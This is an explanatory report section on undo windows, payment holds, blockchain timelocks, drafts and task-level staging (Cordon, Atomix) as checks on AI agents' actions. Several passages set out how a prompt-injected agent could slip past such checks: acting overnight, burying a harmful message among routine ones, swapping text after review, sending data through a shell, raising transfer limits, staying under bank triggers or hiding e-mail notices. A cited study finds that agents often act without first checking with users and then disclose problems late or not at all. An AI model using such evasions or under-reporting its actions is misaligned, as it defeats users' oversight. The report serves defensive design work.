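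Data on deleted posts suggest roughly how quickly people change their minds. In a survey reported in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), people who had deleted posts estimated that 24% of their deletions came within two minutes of posting and 35% after more than a week. The paper also cites earlier Twitter research in which 22% of deletions came within a minute.

An exponential curve doesn't fit this pattern, because one that reaches 24% at two minutes has a mean of about 7 minutes and would put almost every deletion within the first hour. If people notice errors on a similar schedule, the illustration above gives too low a share of errors noticed within the first minute and too high a share within half an hour. But people delete posts for reasons other than error, and many of the late deletions were of outdated posts. Excluding deletions after the first week raises the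 share within two minutes to 37%.

*Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (2022), which covers more than 200,000 users over four weeks, reports that about 11% of tweets were deleted. It also suggests that regret comes late because people writing online can't see their audience's reaction, so they are slow to repair a mistake. This is a problem for undo windows that delay sending, because nobody has received the message yet and no angry reply can alert the user to an error, as one might after a tweet. The user has to find the error from the notice alone.

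A pause before posting doesn't necessarily reduce regret. Twitter tested a prompt that invited people to reconsider a possibly offensive tweet before posting it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that the prompt reduced offensive content but did not significantly change how often people deleted tweets afterwards. However, the test used a prompt rather than a timer, and deletions are an indirect measure of regret.

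No published trial appears to have measured how often people cancel an agent's actions during an undo window. *UndoBench* includes messaging among its eight kinds of task, but it tests whether agents can recover from faults, not whether users catch a bad message. The value of *a* for an agent's users is therefore unknown. The Facebook studies are a poor guide to it because their participants were at the screen and had written the posts themselves.

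### When nobody is watching

Agents often work while their users are asleep. If an agent queues an e-mail at 3 a.m. with a 30-minute window, it is sent at 3:30, before a user who wakes at seven can cancel it. Shi and DiFranzo argue more generally that a checkpoint after delivery comes too late to count as consent. They found that only 6 of the 63 public documents they examined clearly showed where an agent system places its checkpoints, so a buyer often can't tell whether a product will notify users in time.

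A simple remedy is to run the timer only while the user is active. The 3 a.m. e-mail would then leave half an hour after the user sits down to work. The delay matters little for most overnight mail, since the recipients are asleep too. If the user goes on holiday, though, the outbox becomes a review queue, where mail waits until they return or someone else reviews it.

An undo window can be too short when many messages are queued at once. If the assistant queues forty replies together and the user needs 30 seconds to check each, checking them all takes 20 minutes, so with ten-minute windows half are sent unread. The harness can give the batch a longer window or stagger the release times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a chronological log of the agent's actions with an Undo button beside each reversible one. It also recommends telling the user clearly when undo is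 no longer possible and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up e-mail. Chronological order is a poor choice for a crowded outbox, because a dangerous message far down the list may be sent before the user reaches it. Messages to new recipients and messages with attachments should come first.

Urgent messages need a way around the timer. The Facebook pilot had a "Post now" button, and some participants wanted it to be easier to see. Wang and colleagues worried that people would click a more prominent button out of habit, which is also the weakness of approval prompts. The user of an office assistant could exempt a few recipients in advance, such as close colleagues, and release other urgent messages by hand. Releasing a message by hand is still a form of confirmation, but it applies only to mail that can't wait.

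The agent must not decide what counts as urgent, because an attacker who hijacked it would label the theft urgent. The timer and the notices also have to be outside the agent's control. The notices could go to the user's phone, for instance. Even then, a hijacked agent could act at night, bury the harmful message among routine ones, or queue an innocent message and replace the text after the user has looked. The harness can counter these moves by pausing the timer while the user is away, limiting how many messages can wait at once, and restarting the timer whenever a message changes. None of this helps if the agent can also send the data through a shell or a browser, bypassing the outbox.

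The harness should also write the notice itself, from the actual recipients and text, because even agents that nobody has attacked report unreliably. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where the data gave a reason to check with the user before acting. Agents acted more often when the action could be undone, and disclosed little about it. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs where they acted. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better with an irreversible cancellation. In 63% of the runs where it acted, it mentioned that a second record also matched the request, but only after the cancellation had gone through. With an undo window, such a late disclosure could still be useful, because the user would read it before the action took effect.

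### Delayed deletion

An undo window suits deletion better than sending, because delaying permanent deletion causes little inconvenience. When the assistant deletes an old invoice, the file leaves the user's folder at once but stays in the trash, typically for weeks. In the formula, *c* falls to roughly the price of storage, so *w* can be long enough even for users who are slow to notice a mistake.

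A harness can let an agent delete ordinary files without asking if the agent can't empty the trash. Some business services also keep a copy for administrators after the user has emptied the trash. An agent that holds only the user's credentials can't remove that copy, so the copy can survive an attack that empties the trash.

Where a service has no trash folder, the harness can create the equivalent. Patil and colleagues suggest keeping a local copy of an e-mail before deleting it, but the copy takes extra storage and is one more place from which private mail can leak. The same objection applies to any delayed deletion when the purpose is to get rid of the data. For example, if a customer has asked a company to erase their data, a trash folder delays the erasure.

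Waghmare and Sufi warn that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act without approval. Their conditions include that someone has verified the recovery path and that later work is protected. For a trash folder, this means checking that a restored folder keeps its sharing settings and that a restored file doesn't overwrite a newer one with the same name. Even a long retention period can be too short for files that people rarely open. Someone who needs last year's tax records every April may not notice they are gone until months after the trash has emptied.

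Cloud providers use a similar delay for encryption keys. A mistake there can be much worse, because destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. When an administrator schedules a deletion, the provider disables the key for a waiting period before destroying it. Any program that still depends on the key fails during that period, while someone can still cancel the deletion. With a file in the trash, people find out only if they look for it. A harness could do the same for shared folders as providers do for keys, blocking access for a week before deleting anything so that whoever still needs the files finds out in time.

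## Holds and cooling-off periods on payments

When the office assistant orders toner, the harness can hold the order in the outbox as it would an e-mail. Once the harness submits the order, the card payment goes through several more stages. At most of them someone can still stop or reverse it, but rarely the user, because control passes to the shop and then to the bank.

### One card purchase from order to dispute

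Suppose the toner costs $80 and the assistant pays on a shop's website with the user's credit card.

1. *Before the order.* The harness holds the purchase for a set time, and the user can cancel it for nothing. The cost falls on orders the user does want, because the price may rise or the shop may sell out.
2. *Authorisation.* The shop asks the bank that issued the card to approve $80. The bank reserves the money, so the user can't spend it elsewhere, but doesn't transfer it yet. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payment processor, gives seven days as the usual life of an online authorisation that the customer initiated. During that time the shop can cancel, and the user can only ask it to. Cancelling is cheap for the shop, since Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* points out that it moves no money and so avoids a refund and its fees.
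3. *Capture.* The shop instructs its processor to collect the money. It can collect less than $80, which releases the rest. If it never captures, the authorisation expires and the user gets the full amount back.
4. *Settlement.* The money passes from the user's bank to the shop's. The shop can now only send a refund, which is a new payment and may depend on its returns policy.
5. *Dispute.* If the shop refuses, the user can ask the card issuer to reverse the charge. The US rules are in § 1026.13 *Billing error resolution*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The user has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. The user can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

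The gap between authorisation and capture could serve as an undo window, but many shops leave no gap. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*, written for online shops that take payments through Stripe, explains that the two steps happen together by default and advises most merchants to keep it that way. Even if a shop has turned on later capture, Stripe automatically captures payments for purchases made through AI agents unless the merchant has also changed a setting in Stripe's own dashboard.

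Stripe is testing timed capture, which lets a merchant delay collecting a payment by a set number of hours or days. A shop could use it to allow a day for cancelling any order an agent places. But the shop decides whether to offer this, and it would rather keep the sale, so the user can rely only on a hold before the order is placed.

### Bank and blockchain transfers

An instant bank transfer has no separate capture step. The sender's bank can refuse or delay the payment before sending it, but afterwards it can only ask the receiving bank to return whatever is left. Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* notes that the speed of Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, has made money lost to scams very difficult to recover.

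UK banks must now repay most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 438,300 claims in the year to March 2026, of which 301,500 qualified for the scheme. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

The scheme covers scams, so it doesn't help a user whose agent pays the right supplier twice. It may not cover a hijacked agent either. The Financial Conduct Authority's *FG24/6* (2024) describes APP fraud as deceiving someone into authorising a payment, but in a prompt injection the attacker deceives the agent rather than the user.

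A blockchain transfer is harder still to reverse. Before the network confirms it, the sender can sometimes replace it with another transaction that pays a higher fee. After that, no bank or operator can take the money back, and the sender depends on the recipient to return it. (Some companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, but they have to act before the thief exchanges the tokens for something else.)

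### Delays that banks impose

UK banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, allow them longer when they suspect fraud. If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It can then delay the payment until the end of Friday, but only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or another relevant party and decide whether to pay.

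The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Tuesday that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. It is liable for any charges and interest that the delay causes, whether or not it eventually makes the payment, which gives it a reason not to delay payments carelessly.

The power applies to sterling payments within the UK, but not to those initiated by or through the payee, which excludes ordinary card purchases. A bank could use it to delay a transfer ordered by a hijacked agent if the bank noticed something odd about the transfer. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, because they don't involve fraud.

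The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes a safeguard with a fixed trigger for accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a digital transaction would bring the total withdrawn over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with every later transaction from the account. The bank informs the customer at once, and a customer who recognises a scam can cancel. Otherwise the bank automatically releases a held payment after 24 hours.

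Suppose an agent transfers S$25,000 from a S$60,000 account in the morning and tries to transfer another S$10,000 in the afternoon. The bank stops the second transfer because it would bring the total to 58% of the balance, but the first S$25,000 has already gone. A hijacked agent could also stay below the trigger by taking S$29,000 on the first day. The remaining S$31,000 would be below the S$50,000 minimum, so this safeguard would not cover it the next day, although the banks also hold transactions on other grounds.

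A cooling-off period delays a change to the account instead of a payment. In December 2021, fraudsters tricked some 469 customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC into revealing their banking credentials, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to tighten digital banking security*. Singapore's banks and its central bank responded with measures that included a wait of at least 12 hours before a new soft token (an app that approves transactions) becomes active on a phone, and a cooling-off period before key account changes, according to *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster the security of digital banking*.

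Banks can apply the same delay to a new payee or a higher transfer limit. Without one, a hijacked agent with access to the settings could raise the limit and empty the account a minute later. The Singapore package also required banks to notify customers at their existing phone number or e-mail address when someone asked to change either. A hijacked agent that manages the user's mailbox could hide the e-mail notice, so only the phone notice is safe for that user.

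### Effects on fraud and on honest customers

The best figures on fraud come from the UK, though they don't isolate the effect of holds. The Payment Systems Regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate mandatory reimbursement and the publication of each bank's fraud record. The consultancy's *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses to authorised push payment fraud over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after mandatory reimbursement began. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* also reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams and a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

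Frontier Economics excluded the payment delay legislation from the scope of its evaluation. But FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* gives 7 October 2024 as the start of reimbursement, and the delay power followed only 23 days later, so some of the fall may be due to holds. The policies also reinforce each other, because a bank that must repay victims has more reason to stop a suspicious transfer.

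There is less evidence on delays to legitimate payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) concludes that stronger fraud controls appear to have made some payments harder to complete, with limited evidence of material wider harm to consumers or businesses. That conclusion covers all the controls that banks tightened, including checks that don't delay payments.

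Singapore's results are also hard to attribute to any one measure. Along with the 2022 cooling-off periods, banks removed clickable links from their e-mails and texts and lowered the default threshold for transfer alerts to S$100 or less. A later fall in phishing could have come from any of these changes. Scam cases fell by 26% and losses by 12.6% in the first half of 2025, before the 24-hour hold existed, so a further fall afterwards wouldn't prove that the hold worked.

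Judging a hold properly requires knowing how many payments it stopped, how many of those were fraudulent, and how much the delay harmed everyone else. Neither country's authorities appear to have published these figures.

### Timelocks on blockchains

Blockchain users can build a delay into the rules that control their money, since they have no bank to delay a payment for them. A timelock prevents a transaction from taking effect before a set time. The simplest kind only postpones the payment, so an owner who wants it to be cancellable needs a second rule that lets someone stop it during the wait.

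For example, a user could keep $10,000 in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) with a 24-hour timelock. The agent's key can request a withdrawal but not complete one. The contract records the amount and destination and starts the 24-hour delay. The user's own key can cancel the request during the delay. Otherwise, the contract allows the transfer when the delay ends.

The delay protects the user against a hijacked agent as long as the agent can't shorten it or use the cancelling key. A well-designed contract therefore also delays changes to its own settings, so that an attacker can't set the wait to zero and withdraw at once.

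Unlike the UK rule, the timelock doesn't require suspicion of fraud, so it also catches honest mistakes, but it delays every legitimate withdrawal just as long. A user who wanted the agent to make quick payments would have to keep a small sum outside the contract and accept that the agent could lose it.

### What the user can recover after settlement

If the seller won't refund a settled payment, the user's legal position in the US depends on how the agent paid.

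Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and other unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code. According to the official commentary, this exclusion applies even when that person, such as a relative or colleague, goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss on any transfer made before they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. A user who gives an agent a debit card and a $100 limit therefore probably can't make the bank return a $400 payment.

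How this applies to software is somewhat uncertain, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. But according to a legal analysis published on Mondaq, the matter is largely settled, and users are responsible whether they gave their credentials to a human or an AI. A bank could argue that the user gave the card to the company that runs the agent, or that the user made the transfer and the agent was merely a tool.

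Credit cards come under Regulation Z, and the commentary in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* has the same rule on exceeded authority. Credit cards do give the user extra protection through the right to dispute goods that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The user has a good case if the shop sends the wrong toner, but a much weaker one if the agent ordered the wrong toner and the shop sent exactly that. The rule also refers to acceptance by "the consumer's designee", and a shop could argue that the agent was one.

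A credit card user can also raise most claims against a seller with the card issuer. They must first try to resolve the dispute with the seller, the amount must exceed $50, and the purchase must generally have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. The seller must have done something wrong under other law, so this right doesn't create a claim against a shop that sold what the agent ordered.

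The two regulations differ more when an attacker has hijacked the agent. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. That definition probably covers an attacker who tricks the agent into revealing a debit card number and then uses it. The definition fits less well when the attacker gets the agent to make the payment, since the attacker never obtains the card. Regulation Z also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which seems to fit both cases. If the issuer agrees that the charge was unauthorised, the cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing for an online order made with the card number alone.

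Regulation E doesn't cover payments that an office assistant makes from a company's bank account. State law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies instead. According to the Mondaq analysis, the company generally bears the loss, even from a payment nobody authorised, if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

The company that provides the agent might have to pay, but the same analysis concludes that current law doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. It says the answer will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that matches every stated preference but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider could reply that nobody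 specified this.

### The wrong ticket for $400

Suppose a user in the US asks for a flight on 14 May, and the agent chooses a non-refundable $400 ticket for 15 May.

| When the user acts | Who can stop or reverse the payment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| During a one-hour hold before purchase | The user | No loss, but the fare for the right day may have risen |
| After authorisation, before capture | The seller | No loss if the seller agrees, but it may already have taken the money |
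| After settlement, through a dispute | The card issuer | Probably a $400 loss, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered |

Cancelling a card payment before capture doesn't by itself cancel the contract, so the seller may still insist on the fare.

US airline rules give users a better chance to undo a purchase. Under eCFR's *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*, an airline must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or allow cancellation without penalty for at least 24 hours, if the customer books a week or more before departure. The US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* explains that this also covers tickets sold as non-refundable, but not bookings through online travel agencies or other third parties. An agent that books through a travel site to save $10 may therefore lose the user's 24-hour chance to recover the full $400.

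As a rough example, suppose one $400 ticket in 20 is wrong and the user catches half of the errors during a one-hour hold before purchase. The hold saves an average of $10 per ticket (0.05 × 0.5 × $400). A 10% chance that the fare rises by $50 during that hour costs $5 on average, so the hold is worthwhile. If the airline allows free cancellation, the agent can buy immediately and lock in the fare. If the user then catches 80% of errors within 24 hours, this saves $16 per ticket with no risk of a higher fare. The harness should therefore hold only bookings without free cancellation, and it should check the terms with the airline instead of trusting the agent's description.

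### Urgent purchases and coached victims

A delay can ruin a purchase that depends on timing. The Association of Banks in Singapore acknowledges this and advises customers to plan payments such as share purchases in advance to avoid fees. To reduce the problem, the banks exempt recurring payments and bills from recognised organisations. A customer with an urgent payment can verify it with the bank and have it released early.

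An agent can often reserve first and pay later, as with a free airline hold. This doesn't work for an auction or a sale that ends in ten minutes. In those cases, the user has to either approve the purchase or let the agent spend up to a fixed limit without a hold.

The Singaporean banks call the 24-hour hold a "cognitive break" for victims who authorised the payment themselves, but a fraudster can stay on the phone and coach the victim during the hold. The victim doesn't have to lie to the bank, because the money goes out automatically if they do nothing. A longer hold gives relatives or the bank more time to intervene, and the UK rule lets the bank question the customer and refuse to pay. Neither will stop every victim who is convinced the payment is genuine.

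Holds may work better against prompt injection than against scams that deceive the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker has deceived the agent, but the user has heard no story about a frozen account or a relative in trouble, so a notice of a $5,000 payment to a stranger should look wrong to them. This advantage disappears if the user asks the agent about the payment and believes its answer, or if the agent can answer the bank's questions itself. As with delayed e-mail, the notice should not come from the agent, and the bank should accept a request for early release only through a device or phone line that the agent can't use.

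## Drafts and staged changes held for review

A draft does nothing until someone releases it, whereas an action under an undo window or a payment hold goes ahead unless someone stops it. The simplest staged design is an agent that can write messages but can't send them. For example, an office assistant could leave forty replies in the drafts folder overnight, and its user could read them in the morning and send the good ones. A coding agent can do the same with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code that takes effect only when a person merges it into the main version.

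Drafts and staged changes stop a hijacked agent only if its credentials enforce the limit, not just its instructions. For example, its mail key could allow it to create drafts but not send them.

The user still has to confirm a draft by sending it, but this is easier than approving the action in advance. The agent can keep working in the meantime, and the user can fix one sentence instead of refusing the whole message. But if the user is away, the message isn't sent until they return.

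Drafts protect the user only if outsiders can't see them and no other program acts on them. Anyone can read a pull request on a public project as soon as the agent opens it, so a password in the code leaks before review begins. Many projects automatically test each new pull request, which runs the agent's code before anyone has read it. In a shared document, colleagues may see a draft while the agent is still writing it.

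### Staging a whole task

A drafts folder treats each message separately, but an agent's actions often depend on one another. Suppose the agent updates the budget sheet, drafts six replies that quote the new total, and orders toner with the money left. If the user then corrects a figure in the sheet, the six drafts still contain the uncorrected total.

Staging the whole task avoids this. The harness gives the agent a shadow copy of the files to edit and holds its messages and orders in an outbox. The agent can see its own edits and build on them, but nobody else can see them. When the task is finished, the harness or the user checks all the changes together, then commits or discards them all.

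Staging also makes commands such as `make clean` easier to judge, because the harness can run them in the shadow copy and show which files they deleted.

Checking actions together can also reveal harm that no single action shows. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a credential for an online service), runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may contain the key, and a check of the Slack call alone has no record of where its text came from.

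### The output commit problem

Distributed systems researchers knew about one limit of staging long before language models could call tools. A program that crashes can restart from a saved state, but it can't restore the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer that can't unprint a character and a cash machine that can't recover the money it has dispensed. A system therefore has to make sure, before it sends any output, that it can recover the state that produced it. This is called the output commit problem, and its main drawback is the delay between producing an output and releasing it.

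The delay in crash recovery is usually short because the system only has to save enough information to recover. An agent's harness has to wait for someone to decide whether the state is correct, which can take all night.

Programs that cooperate can also roll back the receiver. If a program returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to return to a point before the message arrived, and any program that has since received a message from the receiver may have to roll back too. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how these rollbacks can spread until every program is back at the start, which researchers call the domino effect. Several agents under one harness could roll back together, but a supplier who has read the assistant's e-mail can't be rolled back.

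The harness has to hold a staged agent's e-mail until the user releases it, so the agent can't get a reply before then. Suppose the agent needs a toner price from a supplier before it can finish the budget. While its question waits in the outbox, the agent can only work on something else. The harness can end the first batch there, have the user release the question, and start a second batch when the price arrives.

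The number of confirmations that staging saves depends less on how many tool calls the agent makes than on how often it needs an answer from outside. The user can release forty independent replies at once, but a task with three exchanges, each depending on the answer to the last, needs at least three releases before the agent can produce its final result.

The agent's information can also go out of date while a change waits for review. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, consider an agent that has read that a data snapshot passed its checks and may go live. By the time of the commit, the snapshot's version number has changed. Someone may have added a harmless audit note, or the snapshot may have since failed a check, which makes the release unsafe. A harness that compares only version numbers blocks the release in both cases. A harness that rechecks whether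 the snapshot is still eligible can allow the release in the first case, but someone has to specify the right condition to recheck for each action.

### How Cordon checks a task before commit

Cordon (Chen et al., June 2026) is a working version of task-level staging. It runs at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls, and it groups all the calls for one task into a transaction.

1. *Prepare.* Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. It also records which results each later action used, so that it can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the logs. Commands run in a sandbox with no network access by default. If a tool needs the network, a proxy limits it to approved hosts.
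2. *Validate.* It checks the file changes, the outgoing actions and the links between them as one unit.
3. *Commit or abort.* If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

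Here *T* is the transaction, *E* its outgoing actions, and *W* and *D* the files it writes and deletes. *C* combines the user's current intent, the authority the user has given the agent, and the system's policy, all as they stand at the moment of the commit. A transaction can commit only if it satisfies *C*, none of its outgoing actions has been sent, and Cordon can still restore every file. Most of the difficulty is in checking the first condition, *valid*, since the other two are ordinary engineering.

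Among other requirements, Cordon's definition of *valid* forbids any chain of results that leads from a secret to a destination without authorisation, and doesn't let untrusted text alone justify changing a sensitive file. A user's approval covers one action on one object, for one destination and a limited time. The rules need an accurate record of what influenced what, but a language model doesn't show which of the pages it has read shaped a given sentence. A runtime will raise false alarms if it assumes too many influences and miss leaks if it assumes too few.

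#### The test on risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows that combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm, including writes to sensitive files, secrets leaked through a message or a command, and mass deletion. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit.

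In one case, an agent investigating a checkout fault read a setup note and ran a helper command that seemed routine. The command added data to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote logins. A filter that read the command would not flag it, but Cordon detected the change to the file in its shadow copy. In another case, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

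The score of 45 out of 45 deserves some caution because Cordon's developers built the test suite, chose harms that become visible when one looks at a whole task, and wrote the adapters that stand in for rival defences. The result is good evidence that checks on single calls miss such harms, but weaker evidence of how Cordon would do against an attacker who knew its rules.

The suite also contains no harmless workflows, so it can't measure how often Cordon raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues did run ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks. The success rate rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Cordon therefore didn't lower the agent's success rate on these tasks, but the scores don't measure how many questions a user would have had to answer.

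In the risky workflows, Cordon raised 45 approval events when the answer was always yes, 36 when it was always no, and 40 when the answers were mixed. That is about one per workflow, but the workflows were short. The unprotected agent made 162 model calls across all of them, or fewer than four per workflow. A longer task with one approval at the end would save the user more. The experiment used preset answers, so it doesn't show whether people would read the requests, and holding a harmful message only helps if the user refuses to release it. Cordon aborted the mass deletion without needing the user's judgement, which is safer when a fixed rule can settle the case.

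Including the wait for approvals, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon when every request was approved, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. When requests were denied, it took 23.6 seconds because Cordon cut the harmful runs short. Ordinary work has few harmful runs, so users shouldn't expect that saving.

#### Rollback

Chen and colleagues also ran five scripted failures, for a total of 15 trials with each method. After each rollback, they counted the differences that remained in the files and checked whether the task could resume.

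| Method | Median differences left | Tasks that could resume | Median rollback time | Median time for failed step, rollback and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 | 4 ms | 179 ms |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 | 11 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 | 12 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 | 22 ms | 111 ms |

The figure of 73 makes Git look worse than it is. Git's restore and reset commands don't remove new, untracked files, and a failed agent step can create many of them. Adding the clean command removed these files in most tasks, but Git still failed when the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't record. Cordon's rollback is fast because Cordon does much of the work beforehand. Its whole cycle took longer than Git's, though none of these delays would matter to a user.

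Cordon's guarantee covers only actions that pass through Cordon. When a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either refuses the call or lets it through and records that the call crossed the boundary. Only refusal protects the user against a hijacked agent, because a record just helps with the repair afterwards.

#### Letting a model do the checking

A harness could also use a language model to check whether staged work is good enough to commit. The data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) commits each step only if the step passes such a check. Otherwise, it discards the step and tries again. One test compares the model's confidence in a piece of code, measured as the average probability it gives each token, with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence hardly changes the confidence, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent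 retries. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over existing agents on data benchmarks.

This is a check on quality and would be a poor defence against prompt injection. The agent has read the attacker's instruction, which might raise the model's confidence in the action the attacker wants.

### Atomix: running a tool before settling its effects

Cordon keeps every outgoing action in the outbox until the whole task is ready. Atomix, a runtime that appeared a few months earlier, in February 2026, lets some actions run immediately. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) separates running a tool from *settling* its effects, or deciding that they are final.

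In one example, an agent uses Atomix to reserve a flight, a hotel and a car and then send a confirmation e-mail. Atomix makes the three reservations immediately, because each can be cancelled, and the agent receives the real confirmation numbers. Atomix holds the e-mail and returns only a notice that it is queued. If the flight then fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail. This avoids part of the output commit problem, because the agent can work with real answers from the airline and the hotel, but an aborted trip may lead to a cancellation fee.

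For each tool used with Atomix, a developer writes an adapter that sorts the tool's effects into three main classes. Atomix runs reversible actions immediately, holds bufferable changes and applies them only when the transaction commits, and delays irreversible actions until then.

1. *Execute.* The agent calls its tools, and the adapters record what each call reads and changes.
2. *Seal.* The program that coordinates the agents declares the list complete. Atomix aborts the transaction if anything tries to join it later.
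3. *Check for earlier work.* Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker, or frontier, for each resource, such as one customer's order. The frontier reaches a number only when all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. A transaction numbered *e* can commit when frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* it has read or changed.
4. *Settle.* Atomix commits and releases the held actions, or it aborts and cancels what it can.

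The third stage matters when several agents share the same records. If one agent cancels an order while another changes its delivery address, each may act on information that the other has since changed. In 100 simulated runs with four agents, this caused about five conflicts per run without transactions and none with Atomix. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts but made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds, while Atomix added no measurable wait.

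Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether workflows sent e-mails they shouldn't have. In 500 trials, a workflow prepared an e-mail and then had to abort, for example because a later tool failed, a check blocked it, or time ran out.

| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Sending at once and compensating on failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
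| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 e-mails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's result of zero leaks, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row is the most useful for anyone who plans to rely on such a system, because it shows that one wrong label on one tool brought back more than half of the leaks.

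The results for fault recovery were less clear. With a 30% chance of a fault on each call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly (57%), while most alternatives finished between 0 and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying finished 16 of 30, statistically a tie with Atomix, but a replay can send an e-mail again, as the table shows.

When a transaction contains several irreversible actions, Atomix can't guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. If the mail service fails after sending 25 of 40 replies, the other 15 people are left without one. Atomix retries, then stops and records which messages went out. No runtime can do better unless the outside services support a joint commit, which e-mail doesn't.

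Atomix controls when an action may become final, but leaves judging whether the action is good to a separate check that developers can attach. If a hijacked agent e-mailed bank statements to a stranger without causing any errors, Atomix would release the e-mail on schedule. It therefore needs something like Cordon's rules, or a person, to review the sealed transaction before it settles.

### Whether people review batches well

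Staging replaces many small approval requests with one large review, which helps only if people judge the whole batch at least as well as they would judge each action. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which is encouraging. But a plan is usually short, and a night of staged work may include forty replies, a changed spreadsheet and an order, so people may not review it as well as they review a plan.

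The closest evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before merging them. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change spread over five short files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two for about half of the reviewers. Reviewers found a mishandled boundary case more often when it was in the first file (34 of 56, or 61%) than when it was in the last (18 of 50, or 36%). For the other bug, a missing `break` statement, 52% found it in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that chance could explain.

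Even in this small batch, 30 of the 106 reviewers found neither bug, and the researchers had excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task. Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most believed that a bug's position had made no difference to them, so a user who skims the end of a batch may not realise they are doing so.

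Fregnan and colleagues varied the position of the bugs but not the size of the batch. The evidence on size comes from project histories. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a review comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten more files.

However, comments are a poor measure of caught errors. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The share of files that needed one rose only from 56.7% for those in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The risk was lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in both smaller and larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Different kinds of change also come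 in different sizes, and a study of past projects can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of kind.

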